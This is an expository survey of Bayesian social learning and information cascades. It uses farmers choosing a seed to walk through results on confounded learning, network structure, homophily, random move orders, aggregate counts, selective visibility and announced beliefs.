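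The attraction is only local. If the farmers start from even odds, they end up confounded with probability 5/9 if the seed suits hills and 1/3 if it suits valleys. Otherwise, the odds in favour of hills fall towards 2 to 3, where all hill farmers keep the old seed and all valley farmers adopt the new one. Everyone then makes the right choice if the seed suits valleys and the wrong one if it suits hills. Farmers who start from even odds therefore never learn that a seed suits hills when it does.

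Confounding requires some people to have opposed preferences, meaning that the same news pushes them towards different choices. Smith and Sørensen find that with two such types, two options and bounded signals that vary continuously, a confounded point almost always exists, as long as both types respond to their signals over some shared range of beliefs. Confounding can still occur with unbounded beliefs if the two types' preferences differ enough. Adding a third option prevents it, at least when beliefs are unbounded, because the shares choosing two different options would then each have to match across states at the same belief, which would happen only by coincidence.

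### Tastes that vary in strength

Differences in taste can also help people learn the state. In *Social learning with private and common values*, Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006) gave each person a private taste for each option in addition to a payoff that depends on the state. They found that, under weak conditions, the sequence of choices always reveals the state, even where people with identical tastes would have fallen into a cascade.

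In the earlier example, the seed is either good or bad and each plot is 70% accurate. When farmers had identical tastes, learning stopped permanently after two adoptions, at a social belief of 0.753. Now each farmer has a private threshold and adopts only if the probability that the seed is good exceeds it. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a farmer at that same social belief adopts with probability 0.78 if the seed is good and 0.66 if it is bad. These probabilities differ because some thresholds always fall between the belief after a good plot and the belief after a bad one. Farmers with those thresholds follow their plots, so onlookers keep learning from adoption decisions.

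The thresholds have to range widely enough to prevent cascades. If they ran only from 0.4 to 0.6, a cascade would start once the social belief passed 0.78, because even the most reluctant farmer would then adopt despite a failed plot. Learning also slows as the group grows confident. At a social belief of 0.99, the adoption rates in the two states differ by less than one percentage point. Goeree and colleagues warn that beliefs may concentrate on a wrong state for a long time before recovering.

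*Preferences, Homophily, and Social Learning* (Lobel and Sadler, 2016) traces the difference between this result and confounded learning to whether people respond to news in the same direction. The eager and the reluctant farmer both become more willing to adopt when they hear good news about the seed, so the adoption rate is always higher when the seed is good. Hill and valley farmers respond to the same report in opposite ways, so their responses can offset each other. Differences in taste are harmless, and even useful, as long as everyone would agree on the choice once they knew the facts.

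### How many others each person sees

That holds when everyone sees all the earlier choices. Lobel and Sadler show that if each person sees only a few of them, the same variety in preferences can prevent learning. In their example, each farmer sees only the previous farmer's choice, and keen farmers alternate with wary ones. A keen farmer adopts if the seed is at least 20% likely to be good, and a wary one only if it is at least 80% likely. The signals from their plots are unbounded, as in the two-state case, with densities 2s and 2 - 2s.

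Suppose that wary farmers reject a good seed at least a quarter of the time. A keen farmer who sees a rejection then has a social belief of at least one fifth, and so adopts whenever the evidence from the plot alone favours the seed even slightly. This happens a quarter of the time when the seed is bad. By the same reasoning, if keen farmers adopt bad seeds at least a quarter of the time, wary farmers continue to reject good ones at least as often, so neither error can die out. Each error rate settles at about 47%, whereas both would fall to zero if all the farmers had a threshold of one half.

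With identical tastes, a farmer can do as well as the predecessor by copying them, and slightly better by also using the plot. These small gains accumulate along the line, which is known as the improvement principle. It fails when tastes differ, because copying someone with a different threshold gives a worse result than that person gets. This happens even when tastes aren't polarised. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person sees just one predecessor, randomly chosen or fixed, whose taste is unrelated to their own, learning fails whatever the signals. The same thresholds guarantee learning when everyone sees all earlier choices, because the information from many choices accumulates, even though a single choice by someone with unknown tastes carries little.

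*Homophily*, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, helps learning in the sparse case. In Lobel and Sadler's example, the nth person sees one predecessor, and is n^k times as likely to see the one with the closest taste as to see any other given predecessor. The 101st person has a 50.5% chance of seeing the closest match if k is 1, and a 99% chance if k is 2. When signals are unbounded and extreme tastes are common enough, learning occurs if and only if k is greater than 1. When k is 1, about half of all observations are still of people with unrelated tastes, however long the line becomes.

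Some field evidence is consistent with this. Lobel and Sadler cite a study by Conley and Udry (2010) in which farmers learned more about agricultural techniques from others of similar wealth. This finding suggests that people find the choices of similar neighbours more informative, though the study doesn't test whether homophily brings a community closer to the truth.

Homophily can harm learning when people see many others. Suppose that keen farmers, with thresholds below one half, see only one another, and wary farmers see only other wary farmers. If plots are 70% accurate, then once the social belief among the keen farmers passes 0.7, all of them are willing to adopt even if their own plots fail. The wary farmers who would still have followed their plots are all in the other group. A cascade on the wrong choice can then start in either group, and the two groups may settle on opposite answers.

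Such a split is fragile, however. Lobel and Sadler prove that both groups learn the truth if and only if each keeps making new observations of the other forever, however rarely. A single observation of the other group can be very informative, because the observed choice reflects everything that group has learned. If these observations are very rare, both groups may stay wrong for a very long time.

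## Seeing only some predecessors

Most farmers see what a few neighbours planted and know little about everyone else. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2008, final version 2011), Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues asked how little people can see and still learn the truth. Their model keeps the two states, the fixed order and the assumption that everyone wants the same thing, but the nth farmer sees the choices of only a random set of predecessors, called a *neighbourhood*. Everyone knows the probabilities with which each neighbourhood is drawn. Each draw is independent of the other draws, of the plots and of the seed's quality. Farmers know whose choices they are seeing, but not whose choices those people saw.

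### Expanding observations

A network has *expanding observations* if, for every fixed number K,

P(the nth farmer sees nobody after farmer K) → 0 as n → ∞.

A farmer who sees nobody at all counts as seeing nobody after K. So for any early group, latecomers almost certainly see someone outside it.

Suppose instead that everyone sees only the first farmer. With the second kind of plot, for which private beliefs are unbounded, the first farmer is right 75% of the time. Every later farmer, from the second to the millionth, combines that choice with their own plot and is right 81.25% of the time. Watching the first hundred farmers would raise this limit, but not to 100%, because the results from a fixed number of plots can always be misleading. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that learning fails in every network without expanding observations.

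The condition is mild. It holds if everyone sees the whole line or only the previous farmer. It also holds if everyone sees one predecessor picked at random, because the chance of picking one of the first K shrinks towards zero. It can hold even if the network splits into two halves, with odd-numbered farmers seeing only odd-numbered ones and even-numbered farmers seeing only even-numbered ones. Everyone can also see the first farmer, as long as they see someone recent too. They know which choice was the first farmer's and can discount it, which is harder for people who see only totals or who naively average other people's views.

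In one family of networks, the nth farmer sees each predecessor independently with probability A/(n - 1)^C. With unbounded beliefs, learning occurs if C is below 1 and fails otherwise. When C is exactly 1, farmers see A predecessors on average, however long the line is, and a share e^(-A) of them see nobody, which is 0.7% if A is 5. With the second kind of plot, these farmers are wrong a quarter of the time, so the overall error rate stays above about 0.17%. Almost all farmers can therefore be right even in a network that fails the theorem's test.

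### The improvement principle

The earlier proof for unbounded beliefs tracked a single social belief from one farmer to the next. This works only if each farmer sees everything that earlier farmers saw. In a sparse network, information can get lost, and farmers can draw strange inferences.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with the second kind of plot. Farmers 2 to 7 each see only farmer 1, and farmer 8 sees all seven. Suppose farmer 1 rejects the seed and the next six split evenly between adopting and rejecting it. Farmer 8 should then be 96% confident that the seed is good. If farmer 1 had been right, each of the six would have agreed with probability 15/16, so an even split strongly suggests that farmer 1 was wrong. If farmer 1 had adopted the seed and the six had still split evenly, farmer 8's confidence would be 4%. An extra adoption can therefore lower the social belief that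 the seed is good.

The *improvement principle* removes the need to work out such beliefs. If a farmer sees one neighbour, who is right with probability a in either state, always copying gives the farmer accuracy a. The farmer can improve on this by copying unless their own plot favours the other choice at odds of more than a to 1 - a. With unbounded beliefs, such plots occur with positive probability whenever a is below 1, so the gain is strictly positive.

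A farmer with several neighbours can do at least as well as one who picks the most reliable neighbour in advance and ignores the rest. The gain from seeing only that neighbour is therefore a lower limit on the gain from seeing them all.

Now suppose that everyone from some position onwards is right with probability at least a. Because of expanding observations, farmers much later in the line almost certainly see one of these farmers. From some later position onwards, everyone is therefore right with probability at least a plus half the guaranteed gain. Repeating the argument gives a rising sequence of accuracy levels, which must converge because no level can exceed 1. The limit cannot be below 1, because a further gain would still be possible there, so the levels converge to 1 and asymptotic learning occurs.

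The argument still has a technical gap, because the accuracy guaranteed to a farmer might conceivably be lower with a better neighbour. Acemoglu and colleagues close it by noting that a farmer can always add random errors to what a better neighbour did and treat that neighbour as a worse one, so the worse neighbour's guarantee still applies.

The guaranteed gain can be tiny. For the second kind of plot, their formula guarantees a gain of (1 - a)⁴/32, which is about 0.0001 at a = 0.75, while the actual gain is (1 - a)², or 0.0625. The proof only requires the guaranteed gain to stay above zero until a reaches 1.

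### A chain of farmers

In the sparsest interesting case, the farmers form a chain and each sees only the one before. With the second kind of plot, if one farmer is wrong with probability e, the next is wrong with probability e - e². The table compares this chain with the network in which everyone watches the first farmer, and with a chain that has the first kind of plot, for which beliefs are bounded.

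| Position in line | Unbounded beliefs, sees the previous farmer | Unbounded beliefs, sees only the first farmer | Bounded beliefs, sees the previous farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% right | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 65.6% |
| 3 | 84.8% | 81.3% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 93.1% | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 99.1% | 81.3% | 74.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 81.3% | 75% |

With unbounded beliefs, the chain also settles permanently on the right choice. A farmer whose predecessor was right chooses wrongly with probability e², while one whose predecessor was wrong chooses correctly with probability 2e - e². Since e falls roughly as 1/n, the sum of the first probability over all farmers is finite, while the sum of the second is infinite.

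But a late mistake can last a long time, because the next farmer can't see that it broke a long run. That farmer sees only a choice that is right 99% of the time. If the hundredth farmer is wrong, there is a 26% chance that the next hundred are all wrong too.

With the first kind of plot, the gain from each link is 2(0.75 - a)². The gain falls to zero when a reaches 75%, because no plot gives strong enough evidence to outweigh the choice of a neighbour who is right that often. Farmers who see every earlier choice also end up being right 75% of the time.

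This reflects a more general result. Lobel and Sadler (2015), in *Information diffusion in networks through social learning*, proposed a weaker standard than asymptotic learning. They say information *diffuses* if late-comers do at least as well as an imaginary expert who always receives one of the strongest possible signals. For the first kind of plot, that expert is right 75% of the time. If neighbourhoods are independent, expanding observations are necessary and sufficient for diffusion, whatever the signals. Earlier work had found that a herd is at least as reliable as the strongest signals, and this result extends that finding to sparse networks.

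### Learning from people who see nobody

When private beliefs are bounded, asymptotic learning fails in most familiar networks. Acemoglu and colleagues rule it out if everyone sees all their predecessors, if everyone sees at most one person, or if there is a cap on how many people anyone sees and the most recent of them comes from ever later in the line. Learning also fails if each person sees a random sample of predecessors of a fixed size.

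The proof for capped neighbourhoods is by contradiction. If learning occurred, a late farmer who saw only adoptions would be nearly certain that the seed was good, too certain for any plot to change the decision. But with some small probability, every farmer up to that point adopts a bad seed. Everyone after them would then adopt it too, so the chance of error could not fall to zero.

More links don't necessarily improve learning. Noguchi and colleagues compare other networks with a star, in which one person sees everyone and the others see nobody. The person at the centre can in effect count everyone's plots, and so avoids the cascades that form when everyone sees everything. A new link helps the person who receives it, but later people may then learn less from that person's choice.

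Acemoglu and colleagues found a way to keep the benefit of isolation while isolating very few farmers. If the nth farmer sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees everyone, asymptotic learning occurs with any signals that carry some information.

Suppose plots are 70% accurate and the line has reached a cascade of adoptions. Every farmer who can see the others adopts, so only isolated farmers reject, each with probability 0.3 if the seed is good and 0.7 if it is bad. Later farmers can't tell who was isolated, but they know how often isolation occurs, so they can judge from the number of rejections whether the cascade is right.

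For this to work, the chance of isolation must tend to zero, because an isolated farmer is wrong 30% of the time. If 1% of farmers were always isolated, the rest would learn the truth, but 0.3% of all farmers would go on making mistakes. The chances must also add up to infinity. If they fell as 1/n², only finitely many farmers would ever be isolated, and a wrong cascade could continue forever after the last of them. The result also holds if the isolated farmers see a fixed early group, provided that no pattern of choices in that group would make a farmer ignore their own plot whatever it showed.

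The theorem applies only if isolation is random, though this is largely a matter of definition. If only the farmers at prime-numbered positions saw nobody, they would remain 70% accurate forever, so asymptotic learning would formally fail even though everyone else would still learn.

People who can see others but ignore them serve the same purpose. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) calculated how often people should ignore others to make the error rate fall as fast as possible. The best probability for the nth person is a constant divided by n, and the error rate then also falls as a constant divided by n. If plots are right 70% of the time, the probability is about 24/n and the error rate about 7/n. Among the first ten thousand farmers, about 170 would act on their own plots alone, and the ten-thousandth farmer would be wrong roughly 0.07% of the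 time. In an ordinary line with the same rule for ties, that farmer would be wrong about 15% of the time.

*Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* shows that even in the best possible network, the number of people who choose wrongly grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the population.

### Choosing whom to watch, and paying for it

In the models so far, each farmer sees a random set of predecessors. *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (Song, 2018) instead models farmers who look at their own plot first and then choose which predecessors to watch, up to a maximum number. If watching is free and beliefs are unbounded, expanding observations arise without any planning, because farmers do best by watching someone recent. Learning then occurs even if each farmer can watch only one predecessor.

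A price changes this result. Farmers with strong evidence save the money and act alone, and some of them are wrong. Suppose that looking costs 0.1, when a correct choice is worth 1, and that each farmer can watch one predecessor. With the second kind of plot, those with private beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8 eventually pay, and copy the previous farmer. Of all farmers, 36% act alone and are right, while 4% act alone and are wrong. The chain therefore settles at an accuracy of 0.36/0.40, or 90%. In general the limit is 1 - c, where c is the cost. (Song prints it as 1 - 4c², but the paper's own equations give 1 - c.)

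If paying revealed the truth outright, accuracy in this example would be 99%, because only farmers who were too confident to pay would make errors. Song proves that farmers approach 99% if and only if the number of predecessors each may watch grows without limit. With any fixed number, there is always some chance that everyone a farmer watches acted alone and was wrong, so seeing someone recent is no longer enough.

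The same requirement appears in *Too Much Information & The Death of Political Consensus* (Cremin, 2023), where some people reject what others' choices imply if it conflicts too strongly with their ideology. Even the unbiased people in that model can learn only from ever larger samples, because everyone in a small sample may have ignored the evidence from others.

With bounded beliefs, however, a price can make people more accurate. Suppose farmers have the first kind of plot and can pay 0.3 to see the whole line. Those with private beliefs above 0.7 or below 0.3 never pay, so their choices keep adding information. In the long run, everyone who pays learns the truth, and overall accuracy reaches 94.5%, compared with 75% when looking is free. But about 80% of farmers pay, which brings the average payoff down to 0.705. They would have been better off with free observation, even with a one-in-four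 chance of a wrong herd.

### When people don't know who saw whom

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that one farmer's neighbourhood is independent of another's. Real observations often overlap. Lobel and Sadler use the example of a long queue outside a restaurant. The diners may have chosen the restaurant one by one, or a tour bus may have dropped them all there. How much a passer-by can infer about the food from the queue depends on which is more likely.

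Expanding observations are no longer enough for learning when neighbourhoods are correlated. Suppose that everyone sees only the most recent farmer who saw nobody, and that such farmers keep appearing, though more and more rarely. Everyone then sees someone fairly late in the line, but nobody has information from more than two plots. With correlated neighbourhoods, learning requires *expanding subnetworks*, meaning that the number of people whose choices could have reached a late-comer, directly or through others, grows without limit.

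Even this is not sufficient. In another of Lobel and Sadler's examples, nearly every farmer sees two people, one with a long chain of predecessors and one who saw nobody, and can't tell which is which. When the two disagree, their choices cancel out and the farmer must decide from the plot alone. With the second kind of plot, the error rate levels off at about 10%, whereas it would fall to zero if farmers could identify the better-informed neighbour. Information does not even diffuse here, although beliefs are unbounded and the farmers reason perfectly.

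Ignorance about the network can also make people defer too much. In a third example, the network is equally likely to be an unbroken chain or one that breaks from time to time. After a break, the farmers who see their immediate predecessor conclude that the chain is probably intact. They copy too readily, so their choices add little information.

Correlation alone does not cause these failures. Information still diffuses if each late farmer sits at the end of a long chain of links that everyone knows about, or if the correlation comes from a shared shock that can take only finitely many forms, such as an internet outage. It also diffuses in a network where each newcomer sees one person and tends to pick someone who already has many links.

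*Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) drops another assumption, that a choice's visibility doesn't depend on what was chosen. If farmers can see only those who adopted a new seed, and the seed is bad, every predecessor they see chose wrongly, however reliable farmers are on average. Copying a visible predecessor therefore no longer guarantees that predecessor's average accuracy, and the usual improvement argument fails. A farmer who knows how the selection works can partly make up for this by learning from not seeing anyone.

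### When the order of moves is random

Friendships usually outlast any one decision, and the people who choose first on one question may choose last on the next. A second group of models therefore fixes who knows whom and varies the order in which people choose. People see only the choices of friends who have already chosen. Signals in these models are bounded, and learning succeeds only if the share of people who choose correctly approaches one as the population grows.

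Learning fails in very sparse networks when people move in a random order. If everyone has four friends, a fifth of people move before all of their friends. If signals are correct 70% of the time, these people alone keep the overall error rate at 6% or more. *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network* (Lu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for any network in which the average number of friends stays fixed as the network grows. At the other extreme, if everyone is friends with everyone else, the order makes no difference and wrong cascades form as before.

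Arieli, Sandomirskiy and Smorodinsky (2020), in *On social networks that support learning*, describe a network in which learning succeeds, crediting the example to Bahar and colleagues. The network has a few celebrities and many commoners, and every link joins a celebrity to a commoner. With 100 celebrities and 10,000 commoners, an average of 99 commoners choose before the first celebrity. These commoners have nobody to watch, so their choices reveal independent signals. The celebrity combines these signals and makes a well-informed choice that later commoners can see. In about one case in ten, however, fewer than ten commoners choose before the first celebrity, so reliable learning requires a larger population with a smaller share of celebrities.

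Learning is possible without celebrities. Arieli and colleagues show that a person is likely to be right if they belong to many social circles that have little contact with one another, because the circles supply nearly independent evidence. The researchers build networks in which everyone has an equivalent position and almost everyone learns, even if a large fraction of the population takes no part.

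Learning can succeed under a well-chosen order in many networks where it fails under a random one. Lu and colleagues let a growing group of people who don't know each other move first, followed by a friend of them all, and then spread that friend's choice through the network. This works in networks where newcomers prefer to link to well-connected people. Random order and order of arrival both fail in those networks when each newcomer makes two or more links. Lobel and Sadler's positive result for a network of this type is consistent with that failure, since it concerns diffusion and a single link per newcomer. But Úradník, Wang and Gao (2025) prove in *Maximizing Truth Learning in a Social Network is NP-hard* that finding or approximating the best order is computationally intractable in general.

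Carefully chosen orders can also be fragile. *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (Guo, Xiong and Gao, 2026) constructs a network and an order in which people learn only if their private signals are less than about 79% accurate. One early person combines five signals, and a growing group then sees that person's choice. Each member of the group also has two signals, their own and one from a friend. If signals are 70% accurate, two contrary signals outweigh the early person's choice, so the group's choices reveal new evidence. If signals are 80% accurate, the early person is right 94% of the time and the whole group copies that choice. Everyone after the group is then also stuck at 94%, so better private signals make these later people less accurate.

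Learning is more robust to the removal of people when the order is random. Guo and colleagues prove that if someone is wrong with probability e, removing any k other people raises this to at most (k + 1)e. The person has a 1 in k + 1 chance of moving before all k of them, in which case removing them doesn't affect the person's decision. Even if all of the person's errors fell in those cases, the error rate there would be at most (k + 1)e. The person also tends to move earlier in those cases, and so sees less, than in a random order of the reduced network, so the error rate in the reduced network is no higher. For example, if someone is wrong one time in a thousand, removing nine others leaves them wrong at most one time in a hundred.

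The same paper's remedy for a network in which everyone sees everyone is to give a small number of members many extra friends who know nobody else. These outsiders mostly act on their own signals and often choose wrongly, but they can be a negligible share of the population. The members who see them learn the truth and pass it on to nearly everyone else.

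## Seeing totals or samples without the order

In most of the networks above, farmers know whose choices they are seeing. People often see only a total, such as a vote count, the number of signatures on a petition or the result of a survey. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the best choice in the two-signal model depends only on the difference between the number of adoptions and the number of rejections, so a farmer who knows the totals does not need to know the order.

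When signals vary in strength, the order can matter a great deal. Suppose private beliefs are unbounded, as with the second kind of plot, and everyone in the line sees every earlier choice. Eight adoptions followed by one rejection leave the social belief that the seed is good at 0.327, below one half as the overturning principle implies. If the rejection comes first, the social belief after the eight adoptions is 0.942. An outsider who knows only the eight-to-one tally has to average over the nine possible orders and gets about 0.91, which is far too confident if the rejection came last.

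### When the minority is the better guide

Sometimes the less popular option is the better one to choose. Callander and Hörner (2009), in *The wisdom of the minority*, trace this to some people being better informed than others and later people seeing only how many chose each option.

Suppose one farmer in ten is an expert who knows whether the seed is good, and the rest are novices whose plots are 60% accurate. Nobody can tell experts from novices. The first farmer is right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.64. This is more accurate than a novice's own plot, so a novice in second place copies the first farmer, and only an expert in second place would choose differently. A novice in third place copies the first two farmers if they agree. A tally of one each is equally likely whether the seed is good or bad, so the novice then follows their own plot.

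Now the fourth farmer sees two adoptions and one rejection. Three orders could have produced that tally.

| Order | How it came about | Seed | Probability, given that seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, adopt, reject | A novice adopted by mistake, a second novice copied, an expert rejected | Bad | 3.2% |
| Adopt, reject, adopt | A novice adopted by mistake, an expert rejected, a novice with a misleading plot adopted | Bad | 1.3% |
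| Reject, adopt, adopt | A novice rejected by mistake, an expert adopted, the third farmer also got it right | Good | 2.3% |

The seed is therefore bad with probability 66%. The single rejection outweighs the two adoptions and is also better evidence than a novice's plot, so a novice in fourth place rejects the seed no matter what the plot shows. If the fourth farmer had known the order, they would have known for certain whether the seed was good or bad, because in every row the first farmer to depart from the opening choice was an expert.

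A lone dissenter becomes more reliable as the majority grows. The dissenter is right 93% of the time at three to one and 99% at four to one. Novices who see a two-to-one tally side with the minority, so only an expert would add a third vote to the majority at that point. These tallies are uncommon, though, and about 90% of lines are still unanimous after four farmers.

If more than four farmers in nine were experts, the majority would be the better guide when farmers split two to one, because two mistaken farmers in a row would be rare. Callander and Hörner likewise find that the minority is the better guide when information is unequal enough and well-informed people are not too common. They add that a lone dissenter can be the better guide even when most people are well informed.

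A group still learns in the long run without seeing the order of past choices if everyone sees complete totals, knows their own position and has unbounded private beliefs. A farmer can copy a past choice drawn at random from the tally and do as well as the average predecessor. By also using the evidence from their own plot, the farmer can do better. A theorem in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* covers this case.

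### Totals that show only one choice

In *Aggregate information cascades*, Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) model n farmers who choose in random order whether to adopt, without knowing their own place in the order. Each farmer sees how many have adopted so far, but not how many have declined. The paper proves that a cascade can start on adopting but never on declining.

Suppose that farmers with good plots ignored them whenever the count stood at zero. Nobody would ever adopt, the count would be zero with either kind of seed, and a farmer would do better to follow the plot after all. With plots that are 70% accurate, the odds that the seed is good, given a zero count and a good plot, are

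(1 - 0.3ⁿ) / (1 - 0.7ⁿ) to 1.

This is always above 1. A zero count may mean that many farmers have declined or that hardly anyone has chosen yet. It is never stronger evidence than one failed plot, however large the group.

High adoption counts start cascades. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck calculate in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information* that farmers with failed plots should adopt once they see two adoptions in a group of three, four in a group of ten, or seven in a group of nineteen.

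In large groups, farmers learn from the count mainly when the seed is good. A count outweighs a failed plot only if a bad seed would be unlikely to reach it. Misleading plots alone lead about 30% of the group to adopt a bad seed, so the threshold is close to 30%. If the seed is good, the count reaches the threshold after about 43% of the farmers have chosen, and everyone else adopts. If the seed is bad, nearly all the farmers follow their own plots, and 30% of them choose wrongly.

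Farmers who see only the number of adopters don't know how many farmers have already chosen. In a group of 10,000, a count of 2,000 adopters could mean that about 2,900 farmers have judged a good seed or that about 6,700 have judged a bad one. A farmer who also knew how many had chosen could tell these cases apart at once. People who see only one of the two choices can still learn when they know more about timing and have stronger evidence. *Observational learning with position uncertainty* (Monzón and Rapp, 2014) reports that Herrera and Hörner proved learning is complete when private beliefs are unbounded, in a model where people know the time and see when each earlier investment took place.

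Cavatorta and colleagues tested the theory on 195 people, who chose whether to invest in a project for every possible count and signal. In groups of three, most followed the theory. In the larger groups, a count of zero discouraged people far more than it should have under the theory. At that count, 51% of people in groups of ten and 54% in groups of nineteen refused to invest regardless of their signal.

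This mistake would have cost almost nothing if everyone else had played as the theory predicts, because the odds that the project was good would have been only 1.03 to 1 after a good signal in a group of ten. But the others were also reluctant to invest, which made a zero count weaker evidence against the project. Given the choices people in those groups actually made at a zero count, someone with a good signal should have been about 62% confident that the project was good. People with bad signals also made a mistake, as they were too slow to follow high counts.

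*When half the truth is better than the truth* (Guarino, Huck and Harmgart, 2008), an earlier version of the theory, suggests that a central agency, for example in health, may do best to withhold some information from the public. If the agency wants people to take up a treatment, the model implies that it should publish only the number who have accepted it. But in the larger experimental groups, people invested no more than 40% of the time, while the theory predicted almost 60%. A low published count may discourage the choice the agency hoped to promote.

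Withholding detail may work better inside an organisation. *Hierarchical Reporting, Aggregation, and Information Cascades* (2006) argues that when lower tiers report only an overall recommendation, higher tiers are less sure what it is based on. They then put more weight on their own views, which makes a cascade less likely.

### Not knowing one's own place in line

Monzón and Rapp show that people can learn without knowing their position in line when both choices are visible. Each farmer in their model sees at least the totals from a sample of predecessors, but may know nothing about when those predecessors chose or how many predecessors there are in all. Sampling has to be *stationary*, meaning that, far enough along the line, a predecessor's weight in a farmer's sample depends only on how far back the predecessor is. With unbounded private beliefs, the average share of people who choose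 correctly then tends to one as the group grows.

The usual improvement principle compares a farmer in a known position with someone earlier. Monzón and Rapp instead compare their average accuracies over the positions they might hold. In their main example, each farmer sees only the previous one and has the second kind of plot. The observing farmer and the observed one are equally likely to be in almost any position, so in a line of n farmers their average accuracies differ by less than 1/n. But if the observed farmers are wrong with average probability e, farmers who use their plots as well as copying improve their accuracy by e² on average. So e² must be below 1/n, and e below 1/√n.

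For a line of 10,000, this puts the average error rate below 1%. Solving the example gives about 0.5%, compared with 0.08% if the farmers knew their positions. The rate is higher because all the farmers have to use the same rule, which makes those near the front trust their predecessors too much and those near the back trust them too little. A late farmer may even do worse than the one just ahead, but averaged over all positions, farmers still do better than the people they see.

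Stationary sampling rules out any lasting role for a particular early farmer. Monzón and Rapp give an example that this condition excludes, in which everyone in a line sees the first farmer and the previous one but cannot tell which is which. Learning fails in this example for the same reason as in Lobel and Sadler's example of two neighbours who cannot be told apart. With the second kind of plot, the error rate levels off at about 14%.

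With bounded private beliefs, Monzón and Rapp guarantee only that people reach, on average, the weaker standard that Lobel and Sadler call diffusion.

### Random samples

A survey usually includes both old and new choices. Smith and Sørensen (2013), in *Rational Social Learning by Random Sampling*, study people who know their own position but see an unordered random sample of earlier choices. Learning is complete if private beliefs are unbounded and the samples do not keep drawing on the same early people. The second condition is similar to expanding observations.

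Suppose each farmer has the second kind of plot and sees the choice of one predecessor, drawn at random from all of them. The chance of error tends to zero, but the ten-thousandth farmer still chooses wrongly about 7% of the time, because many of the earlier choices were made when farmers knew little.

Choices do not settle into a herd either. The nth farmer draws any particular early mistake with probability 1/(n - 1). These probabilities shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so farmers keep drawing the mistake and some of them copy it. When everyone sees the whole line, asymptotic learning and a permanent run of correct choices occur together, but here learning occurs without the permanent run.

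### When some choices are easier to see than others

In the random samples above, every choice is equally likely to be seen. But online platforms may show purchases more often than decisions not to buy, or favourable reviews more often than unfavourable ones. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* identifies when people who understand this bias can correct for it.

Suppose an adopter is visible with probability 0.5 and a rejecter with probability 0.1. The 1,001st farmer sees 200 adopters and 60 rejecters, so 77% of the visible farmers adopted. Dividing each count by the probability of being seen, which survey statisticians call *inverse-probability weighting*, gives 400 adopters and 600 rejecters, so only about 40% of all predecessors adopted. A farmer who adopted with probability 40% and rejected with probability 60% would do about as well as one who copied a random predecessor. Evidence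 from the farmer's own plot then makes it possible to do better, and with unbounded private beliefs the line of farmers learns the truth. With more than two states or options, excludability replaces unbounded beliefs as the condition.

The correction requires farmers to know how many people have already chosen and how visible each option is. An option's visibility must also be the same for every predecessor. The correction works even if one option is completely invisible, because farmers can calculate how many people chose it by subtraction. If 1,000 people have chosen and 200 adopters are visible at a visibility of 0.5, then 400 adopted and the other 600 rejected. Guarino and colleagues' farmers cannot do this subtraction because they do not know the total. If two crops out of three are invisible, subtraction gives only the combined number of people who chose them.

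If some predecessors are more visible than others, a high count may come from many ordinary adopters or a few conspicuous ones. Observers cannot distinguish these cases by simple weighting, though the paper does not rule out some other way of learning.

Farmers can allow for visibility that depends on a predecessor's choice if they know which predecessors they cannot see, because not seeing a predecessor is evidence about what that predecessor chose. For example, if a farmer always sees the previous farmer's choice when it is to adopt and never when it is to reject, seeing nothing means that the previous farmer rejected. For two states and two options, with unbounded private beliefs, the paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for learning. The nth farmer sees predecessor i with one probability if i adopts and another if i rejects. Let m be the larger of the two. Learning occurs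 if and only if, for every fixed K, the product of (1 - m) over all predecessors after the Kth tends to zero as n grows. If visibility does not depend on the choice, this condition reduces to expanding observations.

Treating gaps as evidence can mislead people who misjudge how the gaps arise. Suppose farmers believe every adoption is visible and no rejection is, when in fact each adoption has a 1% chance of going unseen. If the previous farmer's adoption goes unseen, the next farmer takes the gap for a rejection. By the overturning principle, that farmer's social belief that the seed is good then drops to one half or less, however many adoptions came before. The farmer will now reject the seed if their own plot leans even slightly against it, which happens a quarter of the time with a good seed and the second kind of plot.

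So at least one farmer in 400 rejects a good seed, however long the line becomes. This lower bound counts only gaps left by the previous farmer's unseen adoptions. Learning fails for any hidden share above zero because farmers treat a gap as conclusive, although it would succeed if they knew the true share. The paper leaves open whether farmers who already allow for some hidden adoptions would still learn if they were slightly wrong about how many there are.

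## Sharing beliefs, messages or outcomes instead of actions

A choice between two options reveals little about how sure a person is. A farmer who is 57% confident in a seed and one who is 88% confident both adopt it, and later farmers can't tell them apart. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) treats such a choice as the person's belief rounded to zero or one. If farmers instead announce their unrounded beliefs, later farmers can learn the truth by combining even weak evidence.

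### Stating a probability

In the example of farmers whose plots are 70% accurate, each farmer now announces a probability that the seed is good as well as choosing. The first two have good plots and announce 70% and 84.5%, so the social log-likelihood ratio is 1.69. The third announces 70%, which is a log-likelihood ratio of 0.85. Each farmer's ratio is the sum of a social part and a private part, so anyone who knows the social part can subtract it to find the private part. For the third farmer, this leaves about -0.85, the value of a failed plot.

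The third farmer still adopts, so the others could have learned nothing from that choice alone, but they can work out the plot's result from the announcement. The same subtraction works for every later farmer, so the farmers learn the truth as quickly as they would if all plots were public. This holds even when signals are bounded, because a given signal shifts the announced log odds by the same amount however strong the social evidence is.

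Each announced belief already reflects the results from all earlier plots, so a farmer needs to hear only the latest one and add the result from their own plot. Beliefs passed down the line therefore converge to the truth even when signals are bounded, which does not happen when farmers pass on only their choices.

All this requires farmers to announce their beliefs exactly and sincerely. A farmer who distorts the number for effect passes on the distortion along with the evidence. The listener must also know the speaker's starting odds. A farmer who gives any new seed a 30% chance and then has a good plot will announce 50%, which sounds like no evidence at all to someone who assumes even starting odds.

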